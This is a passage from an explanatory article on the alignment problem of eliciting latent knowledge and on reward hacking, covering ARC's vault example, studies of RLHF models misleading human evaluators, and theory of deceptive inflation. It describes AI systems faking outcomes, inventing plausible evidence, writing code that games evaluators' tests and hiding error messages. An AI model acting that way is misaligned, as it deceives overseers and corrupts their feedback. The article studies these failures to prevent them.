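In a review of the post, Vanessa Kosoy compares the problem to the one de Blanc described and suggests a solution. People's world models change as they learn, so their utility function has to apply to every model they might come to believe. Kosoy starts from a loose model that contains the things a person cares about but leaves open much of how those things behave. Each more detailed hypothesis comes with a map ι from its states to those of the loose model. A detailed state s has the value r(ι(s)), where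 r is the person's reward function on the loose model.

The owner already has a value for glass if their loose model contains "diamond" and "no diamond" and allows either one to look like anything on camera, because ι then maps glass to "no diamond". This requires the loose model to include the possibility of a stone that looks like a diamond but isn't one, which the vault's old model did not include. Kosoy also leaves open what a learner can achieve when two hypotheses predict the same observations. One hypothesis could map the replica to "diamond" and the other to "no diamond", and the agent would never observe anything that favoured either.

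Another reply is that a capable AI system will learn from human writing what people mean by "diamond". Modern language models make this far more plausible than it was in 2020. Wentworth answers that a system can understand a request without aiming to fulfil it. Suppose a system's goal is to get someone to press a button, and the person promises to press it in exchange for a fusion generator design. The system may know exactly what the person wants and still hand over a design whose side effects the person discovers only after pressing the button. Even if the system contains the right concept, people still need a way to access it.

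### The direct translator and the human simulator

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, calls this task eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. In the SmartVault, a predictor uses camera footage and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. If a plan tampers with the camera and the predictor still gets the footage right, something inside the predictor must reflect the tampering. Christiano and colleagues want to train the system to report it.

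Their starting proposal adds a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People can train the reporter only on cases where they are sure of the answer, such as when a weak AI system runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. The hope is that the reporter will still answer correctly in cases that people can't check.

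Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training:

- The direct translator computes each human concept from the predictor's internal variables. If the predictor keeps a record of what is at every point in space, the translator searches the record for the diamond and reports where it is.
- The human simulator takes only the actions and the predicted footage, works out what a person who saw them would believe, and reports that.

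| What happens | Direct translator: "Is the diamond there?" | Human simulator: "Is the diamond there?" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | No | No |
| A thief leaves a convincing fake | No | Yes |

The training cases all resemble the first two rows, so both reporters fit the answers equally well. But if the labelers ever make a mistake, the human simulator fits better because it reproduces the mistake.

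Better labels rule out some bad reporters but not all of them. A person could operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the footage with what really happened. Suppose the camera software has a hundred flaws that a person might think of, and the operator exploits number 9 while the observers are worrying about numbers 12 and 90. A reporter that imitates the observers now gets the answer wrong. But a reporter that imitates an ideally careful person, who checks all hundred flaws, gets every training case right and still misses an attack based on physics that nobody understands. Christiano and colleagues consider using AI assistants to help people learn more physics, but they argue that training a network to predict well may take much less computation than producing the same knowledge in a form people can follow. The predictor could therefore still use physics that people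 don't understand.

### Why a preference for simplicity may not help

Training might find the direct translator anyway, because it seems simpler than the human simulator. The direct translator needs only a definition of each concept in the predictor's terms, whereas the human simulator needs a model of human beliefs and a way to draw conclusions from it.

A penalty on complexity can fail because the direct translator can grow with the predictor, while the human simulator's size depends only on the human model. Christiano and colleagues consider a reporter that has to say how many people are in a room. The translation is short if the predictor represents the room as solid objects, and gets longer if it uses molecules, then atoms, then fields. Suppose, for illustration, that the human simulator takes a million parameters and each layer of description between the two models adds 200,000 to the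 direct translator. The penalty then favors the translator with up to four layers and the simulator with six or more. Christiano and colleagues admit that their room example isn't realistic and that the physical world has only finite complexity. Still, the inner workings of existing networks are messy enough that a faithful translation could already be long.

They see more hope in a penalty on computation time, since the translator can reuse conclusions the predictor has already reached. To work, the penalty would need training questions hard enough to slow the human simulator down, and they don't know how to guarantee that.

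A third penalty would discourage the reporter from using anything the predictor works out late. This seems to favour the truth, because the predictor settles where the diamond is before it settles what the camera will show. But the penalty can fail if a careful robber rigs the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can ever notice. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but the theft is still undecided. The reporter can therefore answer "safe" without using the predictor's later work on whether the diamond is stolen.

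### Proposals that change the target

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* invited better ideas and listed the conditions a proposal had to survive. One of these conditions matters for every target considered so far. After tampering, the camera and controls may be cut off from the real vault and connected to a simulation that convinces people, so that no further action reveals anything wrong. Even a summary that predicts all future observations under every possible action then does not distinguish the real vault from the simulated one.

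The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals for its ELK prize and awarded $274,000. *ELK prize results* sorts the proposals into families and gives a counterexample to each family. Several families amount to choosing a new target for the reporter.

Some entrants proposed rewarding answers that vary between worlds with identical footage, because a human simulator can't tell such worlds apart. But a reporter can vary its answers by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick which possible world to describe, among those that fit the footage. A more refined version requires the answers to help a second AI system with a task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. The reporter could then pass information to that system in code, for instance through its answers about things nobody can check.

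The proposal closest to a minimal sufficient statistic compresses the predictor's state until it can answer a large set of human questions but no longer reveals what the camera shows. A reporter without access to the footage should then be unable to work out what a person watching it would believe. In ARC's counterexample, the compressor can do the simulating itself. It works out which answers a person would think likely, then encodes one set of them as briefly as possible. This code is shorter than any that supports direct translation, because it discards everything in the predictor's state that means nothing to people. ARC isn't sure such a compressor is computationally feasible, and thinks a real one would probably translate in some places and simulate in others.

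Other entrants proposed training a system on answers from increasingly careful judges, H(1) to H(N), hoping it would extend the series to the truth. It might instead learn some H(M) that is better than any judge in training but can still be fooled by a good enough fake. Labelling each answer with its judge's number makes it harder for the system to use a single H(M) for every answer. But the system then has to generalize to a label it has never seen, and ARC expects it to behave badly there.

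### Recent work

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of the labelling idea on language models. During training, each prompt describes the evaluator. After training, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any in the training data.

In one experiment, a model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1, and agreeing with it earned s, a measure of how easily the evaluator was led. Training used values of s from 0.5 to 1.5, and the test used s = 0. Models without labels for s accepted 47.9% of wrong answers on average, and models with them accepted 21.6%. The labels had a strong effect in six of nine training runs, but in the other three the models stayed about as agreeable as before.

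A second experiment trained models on politically slanted articles, each labelled with its slant, and then asked for unbiased ones. Labels raised the share of even-handed responses from 49.8% to 64.8%, but the original model, which had never seen the slanted articles, scored 82.0%.

These results show that a model can sometimes use a description of its judge to do better than that judge. But whenever s was below 1, the addition task gave a higher reward for rejecting a wrong answer than for agreeing with it, so the training rewards distinguished honesty from flattery. The results don't cover the hard case of a convincing fake, where no training reward makes that distinction.

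ARC has moved from training reporters to explaining networks. *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) describes a plan to explain mechanistically why a network does well in training and use that explanation to predict its behavior elsewhere. One aim is to predict when a network will stop giving accurate answers, for example because it answers accurately only when it classifies its situation as training. In principle, such an explanation would also show whether a reporter's correct answers track the diamond or what people believe about it.

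Christiano gives the most ambitious version about a 10% chance of success before AI systems make the group's own work obsolete. He puts the chance that explaining a network's behaviour is about as tractable as training the network below 50%. The practical work is still far from the vault example. For instance, the Alignment Research Center has launched a public contest to improve its estimation methods for networks with random weights. None of this solves the 2021 problem in the worst case.

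### Why choosing is worse than predicting

Treating real diamonds and convincing fakes as the same does little harm in a system that only predicts judgments, as long as fakes are rare. But an agent that chooses actions may make fakes common, for example if guarding the diamond carries a penalty of 0.3 and replacing it with a convincing replica carries a penalty of only 0.1.

| Plan | Cost | Judged value | Judged total | True value | True total |
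|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard the diamond | 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Place a replica | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.1 |

The agent places the replica, which leaves the owner 0.8 worse off than with a guarded diamond. Every outcome within a merged cell has the same judged value, so the agent picks the easiest one to produce, and faking a result is often easier than achieving it.

Searching also turns up fakes that few plans lead to. If one plan in a thousand leads to an easy fake, an agent that considers a thousand random plans has a 63% chance of finding at least one, and the chance rises to 99% if it considers five thousand.

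A judge can prevent this by catching only some fakes. Suppose the judge spots the replica with probability d and then gives it 0. The replica's expected judged total is then 0.9 − d, so the agent prefers to guard the diamond once d is above 0.2. Harder tasks need better judges. If guarding carried a penalty of 0.8 instead of 0.3, d would have to be above 0.7.

The agent can also make a better fake. A replica that fools the judge 98% of the time scores 0.73 after a deduction of 0.25 for making it, which again beats the 0.7 for guarding the diamond. Punishing detected fakes lowers the detection rate needed to deter them, but it can't help if the judge never detects any. Christiano warns that such penalties may produce systems that still pursue reward and try harder not to get caught, and he thinks recent evidence has made this look more likely.

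### Evidence from human evaluators

In an early example from 2017, researchers at OpenAI trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, using only feedback from people who compared short video clips. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, so that it seemed to be holding the ball when it wasn't. The researchers dealt with this by adding lines to the scene that made depth easier to judge, which split the cell that contained both the real grasp and the fake one.

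Language models now commonly go through a similar process, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which pushes them towards outputs that a reward model scores highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people could judge a model's answers before and after this training.

In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it and write their own tests. Each task used 250 questions, and evaluators didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

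The question-answering models trained against one of two reward models. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that people mostly relied on a couple of simple tests. This reward correlated more strongly with the evaluators' verdicts (0.59) than actual correctness did (0.49).

| Task and source of reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
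|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points while correctness barely changed. The question-answering models got better at inventing plausible evidence and at defending a wrong answer consistently. The programming model wrote code that was hard to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. In one case its program passed all the evaluators' tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed an evaluator's first test. Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. Their method was nearly perfect on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed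 code, but little better than guessing on this one.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), dispute what the experiment shows. They found that the training code cut each passage from an average of about 5,000 tokens, or word fragments, to 482. For 86% to 88% of the questions, the remaining text wasn't enough to determine the answer. The reward models didn't see the passage at all, so a true argument and a persuasive false one could look exactly alike to them. The language model usually had no way to find the true argument and could only produce a convincing one.

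Chandna and colleagues reran the training with general chatbot preferences, using a newer language model that could read whole passages and reason before answering. They also showed the passages to the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell, as it had in the original run. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. Access to the whole passages thus accounts for most of the gain in accuracy, but something else about the old setup contributed to the original result.

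Wen's team replies, in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, that cutting long texts is common in practice. They withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. Some human feedback is like this, but the original paper presented its setup as standard training and didn't mention the cuts. The question-answering results are better evidence about judges who lack the relevant facts than about RLHF in general.

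The programming result holds up better. Cuts affected only about a third of the problems, and Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if the cuts explained most of the effect. But they didn't retrain the programming model or repeat the study with human evaluators for either task.

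## Inferring values from judgments by modelling what people believe

An owner's approval of a convincing replica is evidence about their values, but it also depends on what they believe happened. A learner that knew those beliefs could try to infer the values from the approval.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a mathematical account of this. An evaluator compares histories, each of which is a sequence of states. A history s has a return G(s). The evaluator sees only some observations o, and forms a belief B(s|o), which is the probability they give to history s after those observations. They judge the observations by their expected return,

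(B·G)(o) = Σ B(s|o) G(s),

where the sum runs over all histories. Suppose the owner values a diamond at 1 and glass at 0, and is 90% sure that any stone they see in the vault is a diamond. They judge a visible stone at 0.9, whichever kind it is.

The evaluator's comparisons are noisy, and the evaluator prefers o to o′ with probability σ(k[(B·G)(o) − (B·G)(o′)]), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and k measures how reliably they choose what they expect to be better. With k = 1, they choose the better option 73% of the time if the expected returns differ by 1, and 95% of the time if they differ by 3. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real people don't choose this way, regard the assumption as optimistic, and expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad.

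### What ordinary training rewards

Standard RLHF treats the evaluator as having seen everything. When that is true, enough comparisons determine the return of every history up to an additive constant, which makes no difference to which policy is best. When it is false, the learner credits each history with the judgment that its observations received. It learns the apparent return

G_obs(s) = (B·G)(O(s)),

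where O(s) is what the evaluator observes when s happens. Given unlimited comparisons, and provided each state always produces the same observation, training therefore favours the policy with the highest expected apparent return.

However, apparent and true returns are equal on average if the evaluator knows the agent's policy and environment exactly and reasons perfectly. For example, an owner who knows that the agent replaces three in ten diamonds with glass will judge every stone at 0.7, which is too low for the diamonds and too high for the glass but right on average. Such an evaluator could rate the policy without observing anything, and Lang and colleagues consider this case unrealistic.

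An evaluator can't generally fix the problem by judging differently. Suppose the agent can choose between the two earlier plans for the vault, one that probably keeps the diamond but may leave the vault empty and one that substitutes glass, and a third that empties the vault. If the evaluator scores a visible stone higher than an empty vault, the agent substitutes glass, and if lower, it empties the vault. As long as the evaluator scores the diamond and the glass alike, the agent has no reason to prefer keeping the diamond. Lang and colleagues construct an example with the same structure.

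### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

An evaluator overestimates a history when its apparent return is higher than its true return, and underestimates it when the apparent return is lower. Averaging the size of these errors over the histories that a policy produces gives the policy's overestimation error and underestimation error. Lang and colleagues use them to define two failures, each relative to a reference policy:

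- Deceptive inflation means that a policy has a larger overestimation error than the reference policy and a higher expected apparent return.
- Overjustification means that a policy has a smaller underestimation error than the reference policy and a lower expected true return.

Neither definition mentions the agent's intentions. Overjustification can be harmful even though it makes the evaluator better informed. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting going through last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

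They prove that at least one of the two failures must appear if each state always produces the same observation, the policy that training selects has the highest expected apparent return but not the highest true return, and the reference policy has the highest true return but not the highest apparent return.

The proof uses the fact that, for any policy, the overestimation error minus the underestimation error equals the expected apparent return minus the expected true return. The selected policy looks better than the reference policy but is worse, so this difference is larger for the selected policy. Therefore, either its overestimation error is larger, which is deceptive inflation, or its underestimation error is smaller, which is overjustification.

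In their first example, an agent has installed one piece of software and can either stop or try to install a second. Stopping gives a return of 1, a successful installation 11 and a failed one −4. The agent can also hide any error message, which lowers the return from a failure to −5 because the user dislikes having errors hidden. The evaluator sees only a log, which looks the same whether the agent stops or hides a failure. The table shows expected returns for two combinations of the chance of success and the probability the evaluator assigns to a hidden failure after seeing this ambiguous log.

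| Policy | True return (success 50%, belief 0.5) | Apparent return | True return (success 10%, belief 0.9) | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Install openly | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

In the first case, the agent should install openly, but hiding errors looks better to the evaluator, which makes this a case of deceptive inflation. The evaluator thinks a silent log may only mean that the agent stopped, so they penalize a hidden failure less than a visible one. With these returns, hiding looks better as long as the evaluator assigns a hidden failure a probability below 5/6.

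In the second case, the installation will probably fail, so the agent should stop. But a suspicious evaluator takes the log from stopping as a sign of a hidden failure. The agent therefore attempts the installation openly, mainly to show that it isn't hiding anything, which is overjustification. Greater trust wouldn't lead the agent to stop either, because stopping always produces the ambiguous log, while a hidden attempt produces it only on failure and otherwise produces a visible success. So hiding looks better than stopping whenever success is possible.

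A second example reverses the ambiguity, so that silence can mean success. A quiet installation is worth 5 more than stopping if it succeeds and 1 less if it fails, and a failure always shows in the log. The agent can also write a long report of a success, but this lowers the value to 4 because the user doesn't want to read it. If success has a probability of 50%, the quiet installation is best. But if the evaluator is 90% sure that silence means success, doing nothing appears to return 4.5, so the agent does nothing. If the evaluator is only 10% sure, the agent writes the unwanted report.

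Doing nothing in this example meets the definitions of both failures. The evaluator slightly underestimates a quiet success but never underestimates doing nothing, so doing nothing lowers both the underestimation error and the true return. Overjustification therefore covers more than its name suggests, since an agent that does nothing isn't justifying anything.

### Solving for values when beliefs are known

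A learner that has B can search for returns that would have produced the evaluator's judgments, instead of treating the judgments as returns. Lang and colleagues work out what the learner can recover this way when it has the exact B and unlimited comparisons.

Let Γ be the operation that turns a reward for each state into a return for each history, by adding up the discounted rewards. Its image, im Γ, contains every pattern of returns that some reward function could produce. The kernel of B, ker B, contains every change to the returns that leaves all expected returns the same, because the gains and losses cancel out under the evaluator's beliefs. A candidate return function G̃ fits the evaluator's choices exactly when

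G̃ = G + G′ + c,

where c is a constant and G′ belongs to both sets, written ker B ∩ im Γ. Lang and colleagues call this intersection the ambiguity. If it contains only zero, the choices determine every return up to a constant.

For the vault, the owner's beliefs form a matrix with two rows.

| What the owner sees | Belief in diamond | Belief in glass | Belief in nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stone | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
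| No stone | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If each history is a single state, any pattern of returns is possible and only ker B matters. The owner's true returns are (1, 0, 0), which give judgments of 0.9 for a stone and 0 for no stone. The returns (0, 9, 0) give the same two judgments, since 0.1 × 9 = 0.9. Their difference, (−1, 9, 0), and every multiple of it are therefore in the kernel. Even with perfect knowledge of the owner's beliefs, the learner can't tell an owner who values only diamonds from one who values only glass, but nine times as much.

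Taking beliefs into account can therefore do harm. Lang and colleagues describe a case in which two equally bad outcomes look identical, while a third looks different and is better. Ordinary training correctly ranks the third outcome first. A learner that models the evaluator's beliefs might infer returns that rank one of the bad outcomes first, because those returns fit the evaluator's choices equally well.

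Observations that are merely noisy cause less trouble. In another of their examples, two outcomes are equally likely beforehand, and the evaluator's observation identifies the outcome correctly two times in three. The belief matrix has rows (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3). If the outcomes are worth −1 and 2, the evaluator judges the two observations at 0 and 1. A learner that knows the matrix can infer that the true gap is three times the judged gap, and so recover both values up to a constant.

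The restriction to im Γ can also remove ambiguity. Suppose a guard at the vault sometimes leaves the camera's view, either to patrol or to rest. The evaluator thinks that a one-hour absence is a patrol with probability 0.9, and that a two-hour absence is equally likely to be either. Two judgments can't determine separate returns for the four possible histories. But if returns are sums of hourly rewards and time in view is worth 0, the only unknowns are the values of an hour's patrol and an hour's rest. Judgments of 1.8 for the short absence and 2 for the long one then imply that patrolling is worth 2 an hour and resting 0. Lang and colleagues give a more abstract version, in which two states look the same but lead to different delays before the evaluator next sees something informative.

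### The toy experiments

Lang and colleagues tested the repair on the two installation examples with a simulated evaluator. They compared a learner that assumed the evaluator saw everything with one that knew the evaluator's beliefs. For both learners, they fitted a reward for each state to the evaluator's exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of histories, then computed the best policy for those rewards.

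| Example | Learner that assumes full observation | Learner that knows the beliefs | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, success 50%, belief in hidden failure 0.5 | Hides errors | Hides errors | Installs openly |
| First, success 10%, belief in hidden failure 0.9 | Installs openly | Stops | Stops |
| Second, success 50%, belief in quiet success 0.9 | Stops | Installs quietly | Installs quietly |
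| Second, success 50%, belief in quiet success 0.1 | Writes a long report | Installs quietly | Installs quietly |

Knowing the evaluator's beliefs led to the best policy in three of the four cases. It failed in the first because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was set to hide errors, so the evaluator's choices determine only a weighted average of the two successes' returns. The true return is 11 for both, but if the evaluator considers them equally likely, returns of 8 for an open success and 14 for one with errors hidden fit the choices just as well. With those values, the expected return is 4.5 for hiding errors and 2 for installing openly.

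The second row has the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute its correct result to luck. Their theorem guarantees success only in the last two rows, where the ambiguity is zero. The conditions are also very easy for a learner, with a handful of states, no sampling error and beliefs supplied by the experimenters. The experiments confirm that the mathematics works as described, but they provide little evidence about whether anyone could apply it to real people.

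In practice, a learner's model of someone's beliefs will be somewhat wrong. Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity and the error in B is small enough, the error in the inferred returns is at most proportional to the error in B. The constant of proportionality can be large when the beliefs barely distinguish the outcomes. Suppose two outcomes differ in value by 1, and the evaluator's observation identifies the right one 90% of the time. The judged gap is 0.8, and a learner that wrongly assumes 95% accuracy infers a true gap of about 0.89. If the real accuracy is 55% and the learner assumes 60%, again five percentage points too high, the judged gap is 0.1 and the inferred gap is only 0.5.

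### Features in place of whole histories

Nobody holds a probability for every possible history of a complicated environment, so Lang and colleagues suggest modelling people's expectations about the features they care about. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) develops this idea.

Their belief model has a set of features, a number for how strongly each feature is present in each history, and a number for how strongly the evaluator believes it is present after each observation. If feature i has value vᵢ, the return of a history and the judgment of an observation are

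G(s) = Σ λᵢ(s) vᵢ and (judgment of o) = Σ εᵢ(o) vᵢ.

λᵢ(s) describes what happened, and εᵢ(o) describes what the evaluator thinks happened. The same values appear in both formulas, so a learner can estimate them from judgments and then use them to score real outcomes. The earlier account is a special case in which λᵢ(s) is the discounted time a history spends in state i.

This can give a convincing fake the right value. Suppose the vault's owner also judges stones in a shop that mostly sells replicas, and gives each of those stones a 10% chance of being a diamond. The features are "diamond" and "glass", worth d and g, and an empty place is worth 0. The owner judges a stone in the vault at 0.9 and one in the shop at 0.1, so

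0.9d + 0.1g = 0.9 and 0.1d + 0.9g = 0.1.

The only solution is d = 1 and g = 0. If the learner knows that the stone in the vault is glass, it gives that stone a value of 0, even though the owner approved of it and could never have recognized it as glass. The learner needed a different situation in which the owner thought glass was likely. It also had to assume that the owner valued diamonds and glass the same way in both situations. Without that assumption, there would be four unknown values and only two judgments.

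Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when any change in the feature values that preserves every judgment also preserves every return. If the feature values can be anything, a model is complete exactly when each history's list of features is a weighted sum of the lists of beliefs that the evaluator holds after various observations. A model with only the vault is incomplete, because its only non-zero list of beliefs is (0.9, 0.1), and no multiple of that equals glass, (0, 1). With the shop's list, (0.1, 0.9), included, glass is 1.125 times the shop's list minus 0.125 times the vault's.

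### Covering the evaluator's real beliefs

A learner is unlikely to know exactly which features a person thinks in. Lang and Forré show that it can instead use a different belief model, as long as that model covers the true one. A model covers the true one if, whatever the person values, some way of valuing the model's own features reproduces both the true returns and the person's judgments.

If the covering model is also complete, a learner that fits the judgments will get the returns right without having to identify the person's own features. Covering means that some assignment of feature values reproduces both the judgments and the true returns. The learner may find a different assignment, but completeness means that any assignment that reproduces the same judgments also gives the same returns.

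Covering is guaranteed when each of the person's features is a weighted sum of the model's features, with the same weights for what happened and for what the person believes happened. For example, an AI system might have separate features for natural diamonds, lab-grown diamonds and glass, while the owner thinks only of diamonds and glass. The owner's "diamond" feature is the sum of the system's two diamond features. If the owner is 90% sure that a stone is a diamond, the system's estimates of the owner's belief in the two kinds must also add up to 90%. The system can then represent any value the owner places on a diamond by giving both kinds that value.

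This is a kind of translation between world models, but unlike de Blanc's method it accounts for what the person values and believes. It can only represent values as weighted sums of the system's features. If the owner cares about having a matching pair of diamonds, and the system has a feature for each stone but none for the pair, no weighted sum can represent that value in general.

A richer set of features makes covering easier to achieve but completeness harder. Suppose the system represents the owner's beliefs about natural diamonds, lab-grown diamonds and glass as (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) in the vault and (0.05, 0.05, 0.9) in the shop. The owner's two judgments can't determine three values, because the owner would make the same judgments if natural diamonds were worth 0, lab-grown ones about 3 and glass slightly less than 0. The learner would need to see the owner judge a case with a different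 balance between the two kinds of diamond, or assume in advance that the owner values them equally.

Lang and Forré propose building covering models from foundation models, which are large models trained on broad collections of data. The foundation model's internal activations would serve as features, in the hope that human concepts are approximately weighted sums of them. One set of activations would represent what happened, and another would represent what the evaluator believes. A learner would use the evaluator's judgments to fit a linear reward to the activations representing beliefs, then apply that reward to the activations representing what happened.

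The second set is harder to obtain. Showing the foundation model the same footage that the evaluator saw isn't enough, because the model may draw different conclusions from it. If the model detects a reflection that reveals the stone is glass, while the owner believes it is a diamond, the learner will infer from the owner's approval that the owner likes glass. The model has to represent the owner's false belief that the stone is a diamond, using the same features that it uses to represent the truth.

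### Where the beliefs come from

A learner can't get the belief model from judgments alone. An owner who is 90% sure that a stone is a diamond, and cares only about diamonds, judges it at 0.9, as does an owner who is certain that it is glass and values glass at 0.9. Lang and colleagues cite a more general result by Sören Mindermann and Stuart Armstrong, that a learner can't infer both how a person chooses and what the person values without further assumptions. In the vault, the learner could ask the owner what they think the stone is, as well as whether they approve of it.

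Modelling beliefs about what happened may not be enough either. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) studies evaluators' beliefs about what an agent can do next. These beliefs matter when people see only part of each course of events they compare. Suppose one route is worth 10 if the agent makes no mistakes and 0 otherwise, while a safer route is always worth 7. Someone who sees only the beginning of each route and expects the agent to behave perfectly will prefer the first. An agent trained on that preference will take the first route, which has an expected value of 5 if the agent makes a mistake half the time.

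Dandekar and colleagues used priming to change people's beliefs about an agent's capabilities, and those people's preferences changed by a statistically significant amount. This supports the claim that judgments depend on beliefs as well as values. It also makes the learner's task harder, because a belief model fitted to people under one set of instructions may be wrong for the same people under another. Dandekar and colleagues suggest that bringing evaluators' beliefs closer to what the agent can really do could help, since it would leave less for a learner to correct.

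Lang and colleagues mention two other ways to reduce the dependence on a belief model. One is to combine many judgments based on partial observations, which are easy to collect, with a few based on full observations, which are harder to collect. The other is to let the evaluator ask the AI system what happened, which requires a solution to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. But the feature-based method needs something similar, since the learner could give the replica a value of 0 only because it already had the information that the stone was glass. When values are inferred from judgments, the evaluator doesn't need to recognize the fake, but some part of the system still has to identify it and describe it in terms that connect to the evaluator's concepts.

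An owner who still has the old world model gives glass a probability of zero whatever they see, so the belief matrix has a column of zeros for glass. Any value for glass then fits all of the owner's judgments. In the shop example, the learner could solve for the value of glass only because the owner already knew that replicas existed.

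## What learned reward models keep and discard

RLHF already relies on summaries that developers train to predict human judgments. These summaries are reward models, which score a language model's responses during training because people can't score them all. Researchers have tested many reward models, so we can check which distinctions they keep.

### From comparisons to a score

People see a prompt with two responses and choose the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, gives each response a score r. The probability that someone prefers response y to response y′ for prompt x is

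σ( r(x,y) − r(x,y′) ).

Lang and colleagues used the same rule for their simulated evaluator. Training adjusts the scores r to make the recorded choices as likely as possible, by minimizing the average of −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). This loss is 0.69 if the two responses score the same, 0.31 if the chosen one scores 1 higher, and 1.31 if it scores 1 lower.

Developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model, as *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes. The language model turns the prompt and response into an embedding, a long list of numbers. A scoring head, typically a single linear layer, then computes the score as a weighted sum of those numbers. Training adjusts both the scoring head's weights and the language model.

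If people choose by the Bradley-Terry rule, two responses to the same prompt are equally likely to be preferred over every alternative exactly when their scores are equal. The score alone is therefore the minimal sufficient statistic for comparisons on that prompt, and the embedding contains far more information than is needed to predict the labels. The extra information can do harm only if the score comes to depend on it.

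Reinforcement learning then adjusts a language model to write responses that score highly. Developers often subtract a penalty, based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, for moving away from the starting model. In a typical run without enough restraint, responses improve at first and then get worse while their scores keep rising. Researchers call this reward over-optimization or reward hacking. In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied how over-optimization depends on the size of the reward model. In much of the later work, researchers try to change what the reward model learns.

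### InfoRM

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, apply the information bottleneck directly to preference labels. Their method, InfoRM, maximizes

I(T;Y) − b I(X;T|Y),

where X is the pair of responses, T is the summary and Y is the label. The second term is the information T contains about the responses beyond what the label reveals, and b sets the penalty on it. Because T depends only on X, this term equals I(X;T) − I(T;Y). The objective is therefore the usual bottleneck with β = 1 + 1/b, and a larger b gives a smaller summary.

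Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for text, so Miao and colleagues train on bounds. For each response, the language model outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution for every coordinate of a latent space. The program draws a random point from these distributions, and a small network converts it into a score. The Bradley-Terry loss measures how well the scores predict the labels.

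The penalty is the divergence between each response's distribution and a standard normal distribution. A coordinate with mean 0 and variance 1 for every response adds nothing to the penalty, but it conveys no information about the response. Any other use of a coordinate increases the penalty, and better predictions must offset the increase. The penalty is an upper bound on the information conveyed, and it can be too high. For example, if a coordinate puts half the responses near +1 and half near −1, with a variance of 0.1, the penalty is 1.73 bits per response, but the coordinate conveys at most one bit.

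Miao and colleagues noticed that responses that exploit the reward model lie far from the starting model's responses in this latent space. They measure the gap with the Mahalanobis distance, which scales each direction by how much ordinary responses vary along it:

D = √( (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ) ).

Here s is the response's position, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the starting model's responses. If those responses are normally distributed, the squared distance D² follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives the probability that an ordinary response would be at least as far out. InfoRM flags a response if that probability is below 1%. The share of flagged responses jumps when reward hacking begins, so developers can use it to decide when to stop training. They can also subtract a multiple of D from the reward during training. Outliers in an ordinary reward model's embedding don't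 reliably indicate hacking.

GPT-4 decided which responses counted as hacked, using a list of known faults such as excessive caution, irrelevance and repetition. The evidence therefore covers only faults that another AI system can recognize. The distance also measures how unusual a response is, not how bad it is, so a hacked response that resembled ordinary good answers would not be an outlier.

For the main experiments, Miao and colleagues trained reward models on two sets of comparisons from Anthropic, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. They used each reward model to train a language model, and GPT-4 compared the language models' outputs, seeing every pair in both orders. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of comparisons that InfoRM won, then the percentage it lost. The rest were ties.

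| Base model | Helpfulness, against an ordinary reward model | Harmlessness, against an ordinary reward model with the divergence penalty | The same, with InfoRM's distance penalty added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 58.5, 13.9 | 34.9, 28.4 | 42.8, 16.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 75.5, 8.6 | 37.6, 32.9 | 45.2, 20.2 |
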